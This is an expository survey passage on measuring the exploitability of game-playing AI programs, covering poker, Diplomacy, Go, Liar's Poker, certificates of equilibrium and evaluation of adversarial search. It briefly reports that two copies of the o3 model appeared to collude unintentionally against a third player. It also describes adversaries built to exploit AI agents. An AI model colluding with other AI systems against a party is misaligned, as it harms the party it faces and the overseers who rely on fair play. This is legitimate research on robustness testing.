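Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, did measure exploitability, and they made the measurement part of how their program plays. The program starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. At intervals it goes through the following steps:

1. It looks for actions whose frequency differs from equilibrium play by more than 10 percentage points, even after allowing for chance.
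2. It builds a model in which the opponent deviates only as much as the evidence requires.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model, using a version that applies $p$ at each information set, and tries different values of $p$.
4. It calculates each response's exploitability exactly and rejects any response that exceeds a fixed budget.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't push exploitability over the budget. Li and Huang call the method confidence-scheduled restricted responses. Their main test used 24 Leduc opponents, half with one or two glaring mistakes and half with small deviations throughout. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. For each method, the table gives average winnings near the end of the matches, the shortfall from a best response to each opponent, and the highest exploitability of any policy used.

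| Method | Winnings | Shortfall | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 | 1.169 | 0 |
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 0 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 0.942 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.976 | 0.143 |
| Confidence-scheduled restricted responses | 0.209 | 0.960 | 0.150 |

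The scheduled method won nearly as much as the coin flip and was less than a tenth as exploitable. The fixed response did almost as well, but it stayed within the budget only by luck, because that method doesn't enforce a limit.

Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that adapt. One opponent computed a new best response whenever the program changed its policy. The program's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated. Without the budget, the program lost 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent played badly at first and then switched to a best response. It won 0.009 chips per hand from the program with the budget and 1.25 from the program without it.

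Because the program is cautious, it is slow to start exploiting opponents. In a separate test on the 12 opponents with small deviations, it began exploiting only one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. The budget is also a weaker guarantee than safe exploitation, because a worst-case opponent could win up to 0.15 chips on every hand, even if that opponent had made no mistakes.

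### Two numbers for one policy

A single score would misrepresent most of these methods. The coin flip looks slightly better than the scheduled responses if we count only winnings, and the equilibrium policy looks best if we count only exploitability, although it gave up more than a chip per hand. An evaluation should therefore report both a policy's exploitability and its shortfall from the best response to the opponents it meets. Johanson and Bowling plotted something similar in 2009, with each policy's exploitability on one axis and its winnings against a particular opponent on the other.

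The shortfall depends on which opponents are in the test, so researchers have to describe them when they report it. It also depends on what the player could know. Suppose half the opponents always play Rock and half always play Scissors, and a win scores 1 and a tie 0. A player who knows which opponent is present can win every round. For a player who doesn't know, the best single choice is Rock, which ties with Rock and beats Scissors, for an average of 0.5. A policy that always plays Rock therefore has a shortfall of 0.5 compared with the informed player and zero compared with the uninformed one. In a long match, the informed player is the more appropriate standard, because one round is enough to identify the opponent.

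How to weigh the two numbers depends on how likely the player thinks it is to face a worst-case opponent. The restricted Nash response makes this explicit, since maximizing its formula is the same as minimizing

$$p \times \text{shortfall} + (1-p) \times \text{exploitability}$$

with the shortfall measured against the model. Applied to Li and Huang's results as a rough guide, this formula favors the scheduled responses over the equilibrium policy once $p$ exceeds about 0.42. It favors the coin flip over the scheduled responses only when $p$ is above about 0.99.

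Both numbers are exact in Leduc because a computer can find best responses there in milliseconds. In no-limit hold'em or Go, a search gives only a lower bound on either number, so a program couldn't use that bound to guarantee that it stays within a budget.

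## More than two players and games that are not zero-sum

Li and Huang's program could keep its losses within a budget because Leduc is a two-player zero-sum game. Researchers can compute best-response gaps in other games too, and NashConv is still zero at Nash equilibria and nowhere else. But a player using an equilibrium policy no longer has any guarantee of what it will earn against opponents who depart from that equilibrium.

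### A coordination game

Two players each choose Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are both Nash equilibria, because a player who switched alone would earn 0 instead of 1. Suppose one pair of players has learned to play Left and another pair Right. Both pairs have a NashConv of zero. If a player from the first pair meets a player from the second, they both earn 0. Each could gain 1 by switching, so the new pair has a NashConv of 2, although neither player has changed its policy.

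A gap is therefore defined only for a profile, a set of policies with one for each player. Left, for example, has no gap until we specify what the partner plays. Two-player zero-sum games avoid this problem because any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use the same game to introduce a measure called vulnerability. It is the most that player $i$ could lose, compared with its payoff in the original profile $\pi$, when new players take over the other seats:

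$$\text{Vul}_i(\pi, S) = u_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi_{-i}' \in S} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}')$$

Here $S$ is the set of policies that the new players might use. If they might use any policy, a player from the Left pair has a vulnerability of 1. Two players who each flip a coin form a third equilibrium, with a vulnerability of 0, since a coin flipper earns 0.5 on average whatever the partner does. But they earn only half as much as either other pair. The worst case is also less relevant here than in poker, because a partner who deliberately chose the opposite side would earn nothing either. MacQueen and Wright therefore allow $S$ to be narrower, such as only the policies that self-play could produce.

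One equilibrium can also be worse than another for every player. If matching on Left gave each player a payoff of 2 and matching on Right gave each a payoff of 1, (Right, Right) would still have a best-response gap of zero, because the gap measures only what one player can gain by switching alone. Both players would prefer (Left, Left), but they would have to switch together to reach it.

### Two opponents against one

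With three players, an equilibrium policy can lose its guarantee even if the payoffs always add up to zero. MacQueen and Wright's example is a game called Offense-Defense. One player, the defender, chooses whether to defend or relax. The other two, here called raiders, each attack either the defender or the other raider. A raider who attacks the defender takes 1 chip from them if they relax, and a raider who attacks the other raider takes 1 chip from them if they are attacking the defender. If the raiders attack each other, neither wins anything.

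Suppose the defender relaxes and the raiders attack each other, so everyone earns 0. The defender would gain nothing by defending. If only one raider switched to attacking the defender, it would win 1 chip from the defender and lose 1 to the other raider. All three best-response gaps are zero, so this is an equilibrium. But if both raiders attack the defender, the defender loses 2 chips while still playing its equilibrium policy.

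The raiders don't have to plan this together. While the defender relaxes, each raider earns the same from either target, so both might switch by chance. The defender could have prevented the loss by defending, which guarantees it 0 and is also an equilibrium when the raiders attack each other. Relaxing and defending have the same gap against those raiders, but their worst cases differ by 2 chips.

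### What low regret shows

The regret that CFR reduces, measured against the best single policy in hindsight, has the full name external regret. If $\pi^t$ is the profile in round $t$, its average over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\pi_i'} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^t) - u_i(\pi^t) \big]$$

If no player's policy changes, this is the ordinary best-response gap. While the players are learning, it is a time-averaged gap in which the same replacement policy must be used in every round.

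When every player's average regret approaches zero, the record of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over combinations of actions $a$, one per player, in which no player would gain on average by committing in advance to a fixed action $a_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[u_i(a)\big]$$

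The players' choices can be correlated, unlike in a Nash equilibrium. Drivers who obey a traffic light coordinate this way. MacQueen and Wright explain that learning programs can become correlated just by adapting to the same history of play.

Players can do worse when their choices are no longer correlated, as in the version of the coordination game that pays 2 for Left and 1 for Right. Suppose two players both choose Left in odd rounds and Right in even rounds. They average 1.5 each, while always choosing Left would have earned 1, so their regret is −0.5. Each player's average policy is to choose Left half the time. If the players follow these average policies independently, they average only 0.75. Each could raise this to 1 by always choosing Left, so both have a gap of 0.25.

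Low regret shows that a player did about as well as the best fixed policy would have against the moves the others actually made. It doesn't show that the others would have made the same moves if the player had acted differently. Outside two-player zero-sum games, it also doesn't show that the average policies are close to an equilibrium or will do well against new opponents.

The average policies may still turn out well in a particular game. In three-player Leduc, a 2010 experiment with CFR had produced a profile in which some player could gain 0.130 by switching. MacQueen and Wright found gaps of at most 0.013 with CFR+ and 0.017 with CFR. They suggest that competent play in this game is close to a set of separate two-player contests, one between each pair of players. If the payoffs differ from such a set by at most $\delta$, and no player could gain more than $\gamma$ in any one of the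 contests, then in an $n$-player game

$$\text{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

For policies from separate CFR+ runs, they estimated $\gamma$ at 0.004 and $\delta$ at 0.009 on average, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The bounds averaged 2.5 times the largest losses they found when they mixed players from different runs. This result covers only opponents trained with CFR+, not two players who set out to hurt the third.

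### Pluribus

Pluribus was the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained it by self-play with a sampled form of CFR, and it also searches during play. This training method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with six players, and they don't claim that Pluribus plays one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, they write that their goal was to build a program that consistently beats humans rather than to meet a particular game-theoretic standard.

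They explain this choice with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to arrange this. Any point on the ring belongs to one of these equilibria, so a player can choose an equilibrium position and still end up right beside an opponent. Facebook AI, which took part in the research, also says in its account of Pluribus that an exact equilibrium strategy can lose when there are more than two players.

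Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus only in matches. In one experiment, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. The professionals had fixed aliases, so they could study each player's habits. Brown and Sandholm interpret Pluribus's fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. But with about 830 hands a day, the standard error for a single day would be about 87 mbb/g, so a gradual decline would have been hard to see.

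The other experiment was closer to a best-response test. Two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Six copies playing each other would break even on average over all the seats, so whatever a lone human wins on average is a lower bound on the average best-response gap when every player is Pluribus. Pluribus beat the two humans by an average of 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15, so the experiment gives no positive bound. Brown and Sandholm report no matches against an opponent trained to beat Pluribus or against several players working together.

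More recent work on multiplayer poker doesn't always measure best-response gaps either. In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained a language model to play a three-player tournament format. They report that it agreed with a poker solver on 78% of decisions, and they give results from two-player matches.

### Diplomacy

Alliances matter much more in the board game Diplomacy than in poker. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centers. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually succeeds only if another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to a different player. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Researchers have mostly studied the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk. The scores in each game add up to 1, so seven equally skilled players average 1/7,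 or 14.3%.

In the seven-player game Diplomacy, researchers usually measure gaps by placing one player among six copies of a program. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines the exploitability of a strategy profile as the average of its seven best-response gaps. The amount by which the lone player's score exceeds one seventh (14.3%) is therefore a lower bound on this average.

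Their program, SearchBot, starts from a "blueprint" network that imitates human players. On each turn it uses regret minimization to search for an equilibrium among a limited set of orders. Playing anonymously online, it averaged 26.6% and ranked 17th among 901 players. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, too slow to train an opponent against, so Gray and colleagues trained a faster network to imitate it and trained the opponent against that network. They also invited the top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses.

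In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) tested their own programs against an exploiter that looks one turn ahead. It samples the opponents' likely orders and picks the reply that does best against them. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) later tested several new agents, each in games against six SearchBots. The table gives some of the results. Each bound is the score minus 1/7.

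| Six copies of | Lone opponent | Opponent's score | Lower bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues' programs | One-turn exploiter | up to 48% | 0.34 |
| SearchBot's blueprint | Trained exploiter | at least 54% | 0.40 |
| Imitation of SearchBot | Trained exploiter | at least 42% | 0.28 |
| SearchBot's blueprint | Human experts | 22.5% | 0.08 |
| SearchBot | Human experts | 5.7% | none |
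| SearchBot | Bakhtin and colleagues' agent trained from human play | 36.3% | 0.22 |

Gray and colleagues describe SearchBot as unexploitable by expert humans, based on 35 games. They also expected it to be much less exploitable than the imitation-learned policy it builds on. A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues' agent nevertheless scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, without being trained specifically to beat them. As in the two-player games, the experts' failure to exploit the agent was weak evidence of what another opponent could do.

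The bounds also depend on how hard the exploiter searches. Against one of Anthony and colleagues' programs, the bound rose from 0.22 to 0.34 and then 0.41 as the exploiter sampled one, two and four sets of opponents' orders. (The last figure implies a score of about 55%, more than the 48% given in the main text.)

Anthony and colleagues warn that a small gap may not mean strong play. For example, seven players could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it. Nobody would gain by deviating, so the gaps would be small, but a player from this group would probably do badly among opponents who didn't know the script.

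Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar problem in DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, and one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, both below an equal share. The problem appeared even between two training runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed. A lone player from one run scored 7.5% among six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled into different equilibria. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attacker's own order, so players with different habits fail to help each other, much like the Left and Right players in the coordination game. These scores don't prove that either run reached an equilibrium, because nobody trained an exploiter against the seven-player DORA.

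DORA plays a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, where exploitability has its usual meaning. It averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck, even though the players could practice against it as much as they liked. But an exploiter trained against DORA won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play.

None of these tests measures how much several opponents could take from one program by working together. Such cooperation is a practical danger in Diplomacy. In a later tournament with human players, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the researchers kept the programs anonymous partly so that the humans would not join forces to eliminate them.

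### Solly

In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all the hands. If everyone challenges the final bid, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it is not. Everyone stays in until the end, whereas most hands of six-player hold'em soon come down to two players. *Beyond Reasoning* describes Solly, a program that learned by self-play with R-NaD to play a small three-player version in which each player holds three digits from 1 to 3.

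To estimate how exploitable Solly was, the researchers trained a separate responder for each seat against two fixed copies of it. The responders won about 1.0 unit per round against a version of Solly that had trained for only 10,000 steps, and about 0.25 against later versions. For comparison, a player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

Three copies of Solly would break even on average, so the later result implies an average gap of at least 0.25 per player and a NashConv of at least about 0.75. A better responder might win more, although a network with hidden layers four times as large did not. The decline is good evidence that self-play removed weaknesses that this kind of responder could learn to exploit. The remaining gap is still sizable compared with Solly's win rate against people, which was 0.17 units per hand (standard error 0.15) over 100 hands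 against two elite players.

Each responder played against two Sollys, so the results don't measure how much two players could win from one Solly. The closest test of this placed Solly against two copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Per 100 rounds, one copy won 15 units, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers suspect unintended collusion, since both copies bid according to their hands and rarely bluffed, which revealed their hands to each other. But most of the winning copy's gain came from the other copy, and Solly's loss was small. Two opponents trained together to beat Solly might do much better, but the researchers did not test this.

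## What a failed search for exploits establishes

DeepStack, Pluribus and Ataraxos all beat the opponents that researchers set against them. To conclude from this that their best-response gaps are small, we must also assume that the tests would probably have found a large gap if there had been one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about attacks on image classifiers. When an attack fails, either the classifier is robust or the attack is too weak.

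The strength of the evidence depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Let $q$ be the probability, before the test, that a policy has a large gap, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it. After a failed search, the probability of a large gap is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

If the probability $q$ that a policy has a large gap is 50% before the search, and the search finds 90% of large gaps, a failed search lowers that probability to 9%. If the search finds only 20% of them, the probability is still 44%. Searches can miss large gaps. Local best response, for example, lost to Full Cards in several settings, although Full Cards was exploitable for thousands of mbb/g.

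### Planting a weakness

One way to estimate $d$ is to plant a weakness and see whether the search finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to its pixels. Researchers have published hundreds of defenses against such changes. They usually test a defense by running an attack that looks for a harmful change within a size limit. For each picture, the planted test works as follows:

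1. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture, some well inside the size limit and some exactly at it.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Every copy at the limit is now a successful attack, so the weakness certainly exists.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network.
5. Try a similar number of random changes, to check that the weakness isn't too easy to find.

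The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11 with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. A failed test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defense, but it doesn't prove that the defense is weak. Passing is also limited evidence, because the attack may miss other kinds of weakness. Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, and an attack that ignored the detector could still pass. For these defenses, the researchers added a second test, in which the attack has to find a picture that the detector rejects.

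An attack's quality also depends on how people implement and run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that runs attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best possible result.

The same idea would work in games. Researchers could make a poker program fold every hand after one rare series of bets, calculate how much an opponent can win by steering play there, and see whether their usual search finds the weakness. The planted weakness should be about as hard to reach as the ones they are worried about. In Go, KataGo's 2022 network is already known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack. If a new search method can't find that attack, its failure to find an exploit in a later network would be poor evidence that the later network is safe.

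### Games with a known answer

Researchers can also test a search method in games where they can compute the exact gap. In 2020 experiments by Timbers and colleagues, one method found 99.6% of NashConv against random play in Leduc when it stored what it learned in a table, and 85.9% with a neural network instead. In limit hold'em, the 2020 version found 69% of the NashConv of a policy that always calls, and the 2022 version found 97%. The share a method finds therefore depends on its implementation as well as on the game and the victim.

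A strong opponent that isn't trained to exploit a policy is a much worse test of its weaknesses than one that is. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc policy with A2C, a policy-gradient method. Its NashConv was 4.78 chips, slightly worse than random play. A nearly perfect CFR+ policy won 0.72 chips per game from it, about 30% of what a best responder would have won.

Good results in small games may not carry over to large ones, as the 2022 version's results against Slumbot showed.

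### Proving an upper bound

With an upper bound on the gap, we don't have to trust the search. Calculating an exact best response provides one, but the standard method visits the whole game tree. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows that a small part of the tree is sometimes enough to bound the gap.

Their proof, called a certificate, consists of the explored part of the tree and a policy for each player. Every unexplored branch has a lower and an upper limit on its payoff. To check the certificate, one computes player 1's best response on the assumption that every unexplored branch pays player 1 as much as possible. One then computes player 2's best response on the assumption that every unexplored branch pays player 1 as little as possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, if the policies are $x$ and $y$, then

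$$\text{NashConv}(x, y) \le \beta^*(y) - \alpha^*(x)$$

where $\beta^*(y)$ is the most that player 1 could earn against $y$ in the first calculation and $\alpha^*(x)$ is the least that $x$ could earn in the second. The check takes time proportional to the size of the certificate, however large the full game is.

Suppose player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 sees the choice. After A, player 2 can give player 1 a payoff of 1 or 3. After B, player 2 can end the game with a payoff of 0 or enter a huge unexplored branch, where player 1 might earn anything from −10 to 10. Under their policies, player 1 chooses A, and player 2 answers A with 1 and B with 0. Player 1 can't earn more than 1 against player 2's policy, and player 2 can't reduce player 1's payoff below 1 against player 1's policy, so NashConv is zero. The unexplored branch doesn't affect this result because play reaches it only if both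 players deviate from their policies.

In general, a certificate can omit every position that play reaches only when both players deviate from their policies, so certificates tend to be small when the policies use few of the available actions.

Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm for finding a certificate starts with only the opening position explored. It solves the game twice, once with the upper limits and once with the lower ones. It then explores the branches that play would reach if each player used the policy from the solution that favors that player. It repeats these steps until the two solutions give the game the same value. The table shows some of the certificates it found, all of which prove a gap of exactly zero.

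| Game | Positions in the game | Share in the certificate | Share after removing unneeded positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel with 6 bids, nothing hidden | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel with 6 bids | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel with 5 bids, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc with 13 card ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc allows unlimited raises, so the full game is infinite, and the table counts only positions with up to 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never had to search beyond that limit, and its certificate of about 337,000 positions holds for the full game.

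### When small certificates exist

In a game with no chance or hidden information, where players alternate and every position offers the same number of moves, a certificate needs to cover only about the square root of the number of final positions. That is still too many to check in Go, where even the square root of the number of legal positions is about 10^85.

Small certificates also exist when each player makes a single hidden choice, if a small gap $\varepsilon$ is acceptable. Each player can come close to an equilibrium by mixing only a few actions, and for $N$ possible outcomes the certificate's size is on the order of $\sqrt{N}\log N/\varepsilon^2$. A certificate for a gap of zero may need every action, as in rock-paper-scissors. Longer games with hidden information have small certificates if the players learn little during play.

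Other games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The game is played many times, and only one player learns what the other played in earlier rounds. Any certificate for a small gap in this game must include nearly the whole tree. Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can take time exponential in its size if nothing indicates where to look.

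The algorithm chooses its own policies, and Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest certificate for policies that someone else supplies. A certificate can leave out positions that are reached only when both players depart from their policies, but a neural network usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, so there are almost no such positions for most trained policies. A certificate can still leave out rare branches, but this loosens the bound. If chance and the opponent's policy lead to a branch with probability 0.001, and payoffs there span 20 chips, leaving it out raises the bound on one player's winnings by at most 0.02 chips.

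### Certificates from playing the game

The first method needs to know the probabilities of chance events. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, extended it to simulators that only let a program play games from the beginning. The new method estimates each chance event's probabilities from the games played so far, then widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error. It widens them by the following fraction of the payoff range:

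$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{|A|\ln 2 + \ln(t^2 C n)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the program has seen the event, $|A|$ the number of possible outcomes, $t$ the total number of games, $C$ the number of chance events explored and $n$ the number of players. With probability at least $1 - 2/t^2$, the limits hold for every policy at once.

The allowance is large. Suppose a two-player game starts with one of 13 cards being dealt, payoffs span 26 chips, and the program has explored 1,000 chance events in 10,000 games. Then $\rho$ is about 0.042, so uncertainty about the first card alone moves each limit by about 1.1 chips.

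In experiments on Goofspiel with 54,421 positions and Leduc with 166,366, the method proved nontrivial bounds after fewer games than there were positions. A bound counted as nontrivial if it was smaller than the game's whole payoff range, which is a low standard. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that the error of any method of this kind can't shrink much faster than the inverse square root of the number of games, so halving the error takes at least about four times as many games.

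### No wins in 300 games

A certificate limits how much any opponent could win, but a match does so only for the opponent that played. Suppose an adversary loses all 300 of its games against a Go program. If the games are independent and its true win rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This probability is 5% when $p$ is about 0.01, so the 95% upper limit on the adversary's win rate is about 1%. More losses would lower this limit but would not limit any other adversary's win rate. When the pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against patched KataGo, the upper limit on its win rate was 0.3%, yet the cyclic adversary later won every game against the same program playing without search.

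Testing several adversaries helps in a limited way. If ten adversaries each lose all 300 games they play, researchers can be 95% confident that all ten have true win rates below about 1.8%. They can also treat whole training runs as the sample. If they train 20 adversaries that differ only in their random seeds and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such runs would succeed. This bound doesn't apply to other training methods, and a single successful run would show that the program is exploitable.

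### Programs that search or remember

All of these calculations assume that the victim is a fixed policy, but a program that searches or adapts during play may not behave like one. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead researchers who query a program for its move in every situation and compute the exploitability of the resulting table.

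In their example, player 1 secretly chooses Heads or Tails. Chance then picks one of two signals, say a red or green light, which both players see. Player 2 chooses Heads or Tails without knowing player 1's choice. Player 1 wins one point if the choices match and loses one otherwise. Player 2 plays perfectly whenever the probability of Heads averages one half over the two lights, for instance by playing Heads on red and Tails on green.

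A program called PlayCache plays as player 2. It plays Heads on the first light it sees and Tails on the other, and repeats those choices from then on. If someone asks for its move on red and then on green, the answers are Heads and Tails, which form a table with zero exploitability. Asking in the opposite order gives a different table, also with zero exploitability. But PlayCache always plays Heads in its first game, so an opponent who also plays Heads is certain to win that game.

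Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness over a series of games. An algorithm is $(k, \varepsilon)$-sound if, over any series of at least $k$ games, it earns at least as much on average against every opponent as some fixed policy with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, PlayCache loses one point in its first game and nothing on average after that, so its average loss over 100 games is 0.01 points per game.

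A program can also be exploitable without remembering anything between games. Online Outcome Sampling runs a new search at each decision, using a form of CFR that concentrates on the current situation. Each search approaches an equilibrium, but different searches may approach different ones. Suppose the search run on red converges to always playing Heads on red and Tails on green, while the search run on green converges to an even mix on both. The program then plays Heads 75% of the time overall, and an opponent who always plays Heads wins an average of 0.5 points per game.

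Šustr and colleagues reproduced this effect with starting values chosen to make the searches differ. After a million iterations, each search's solution had an exploitability of about 0.001, but the policy the program played had an exploitability of 0.17. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it didn't measure how often it would occur without those starting values.

Here a table of the program's actual moves reveals the weakness, because those moves don't depend on earlier games. If they did, the table would have to cover the whole series of games, as it must for a language model that sees earlier hands.

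Hidden information makes it harder to ensure that a program that searches before each move can't be exploited. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* explains that in a game such as chess, a program is safe if each move fits an equilibrium that also plays perfectly from every later position, even if different moves fit different equilibria. In poker, combining moves from different equilibria in this way can leave the program exploitable. DeepStack avoids this problem by keeping each new search consistent with the equilibrium it has been following, although the guarantee assumes that the searches are accurate.

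### Training against the measure

An estimated gap becomes less reliable when it is also the training target. *Exploitability descent* adjusts a policy to do better against an exact best response to it. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) proves bounds on the exploitability of the resulting policies when they are stored as tables. But computing an exact best response at every step is impractical in large games.

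Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, replace the exact best responses with learned ones. If $x$ is the players' current set of policies and $y$ the set of learned responses, the estimated gap is

$$\phi(x, y) = \sum_i \big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big]$$

Training changes $x$ to lower this number and $y$ to raise it. In one version, a network takes the current policies as input and produces a response for each player. In the other, each player has ten candidate responses, and the policies train against the best of them. At first only the best candidate learned, and in some games the others never improved enough to be useful. Martin and Sandholm fixed this by training every candidate, with more weight on the better ones.

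The methods did well in Martin and Sandholm's experiments. In three-player matching pennies, both versions converged while all the older methods tested diverged. They also trained pairs of networks, where one generates fake data and the other tries to tell it from real data. They judged the results by the distance between the fake and real data, which doesn't depend on the learned responses.

The estimated gap would be a poor final score. In the 2023 preprint of *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm point out that the estimate can never exceed the true gap, and that their convergence argument requires the learned responses to stay close to true best responses. If the learned responses don't stay close, training can lower the estimate by moving the policy to where those responses are weak.

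Rock-paper-scissors shows how far apart the two numbers can get. If the only learned responses are Paper and Scissors, the policy that does best against them plays Rock a third of the time and Scissors two thirds. It beats both responses by an average of 1/3 per round, but loses an average of 2/3 per round to an opponent who always plays Rock. The equal mixture is unexploitable but only breaks even against Paper and Scissors, so training would favor the exploitable policy. ApproxED would soon learn Rock as a response in a game this simple, but in a large game the missing response may be hard to learn. CFR policies overfitted to their abstractions in a similar way.

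Testing a policy trained like this requires a new adversary that starts training only after the policy is final and takes nothing from the responses used in the policy's training. An adversary that uses a different search method is better still, because two runs of the same method may miss the same weaknesses. Researchers should also avoid using the new adversary to choose among versions of the policy, because the chosen version may just be the one whose weaknesses that adversary missed. They would then need another adversary to test it.

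## What a small gap says about rationality

In a two-player zero-sum game, low exploitability guarantees a policy a minimum average payoff against every possible opponent. But even when we know the exploitability exactly, as we do for Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, a small value doesn't settle whether the policy is rational by the usual definition in game theory.

### The guarantee

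Let $v$ be the game value for player 1, and suppose player 1's policy $\pi_1$ has an exploitability of at most $e$. Its average payoff against its worst-case opponent is then at least $v - e$. No other opponent can do more damage, so for every opposing policy $\pi_2$

$$u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) \;\ge\; \min_{\pi_2'} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2') \;=\; v - \varepsilon(\pi_1) \;\ge\; v - e$$

Conversely, if a policy earns at least $v - e$ against every opponent, it does so against its worst-case opponent, so its exploitability is at most $e$.

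The guarantee holds whatever the opponent's intelligence, knowledge or motives. The opponent may even study the policy between games, because a fixed policy has the same minimum expected payoff in each new game. But the guarantee covers only the average payoff, so the policy can still lose any single game through bad luck. The guarantee also fails with more than two players.

In a two-player zero-sum game whose value to player 1 is $v$, a player 1 policy with exploitability $e$ averages at least $v - e$ against any opponent. If the opponent's exploitability is at most $f$, no policy can average more than $v + f$ against that opponent. Player 1 therefore averages between $v - e$ and $v + f$, and could gain at most $e + f$ by switching policies. If the opponent plays perfectly, $f$ is zero and player 1's policy is within $e$ of a best response, but against a weak opponent it may fall far short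 of one.

### Acting on one's beliefs

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational if it maximizes its utility given its beliefs. Under this classical definition, a player who is sure of facing Scissors should play Rock every time. That policy has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in rock-paper-scissors, so a small gap isn't necessary for rationality.

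The belief itself need not be irrational. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can justify it with beliefs that fit these assumptions. Rock is rationalizable. I play Rock because I expect Scissors, which you would play if you expected Paper from me. I would play Paper if I expected Rock from you, and you would play Rock if you expected Scissors from me. The chain can continue forever, and it justifies all three moves.

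Bernheim concludes that rationality alone doesn't require anyone to play a Nash equilibrium, and that expecting others to play one is a psychological hypothesis. In one of his non-zero-sum examples, each player gets 3 in the only equilibrium. Two players who ignore it and try to outguess each other average 3.5 each if they are equally good at guessing. Pearce (1984) independently developed the same concept, rationalizability, in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*.

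Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the other's payoffs, beliefs and rationality. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose a certain action. He knows her payoffs, what she expects him to do, and that she is rational, so that action must be a best response to her expectations. The same reasoning applies to every action Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so their expectations form an equilibrium.

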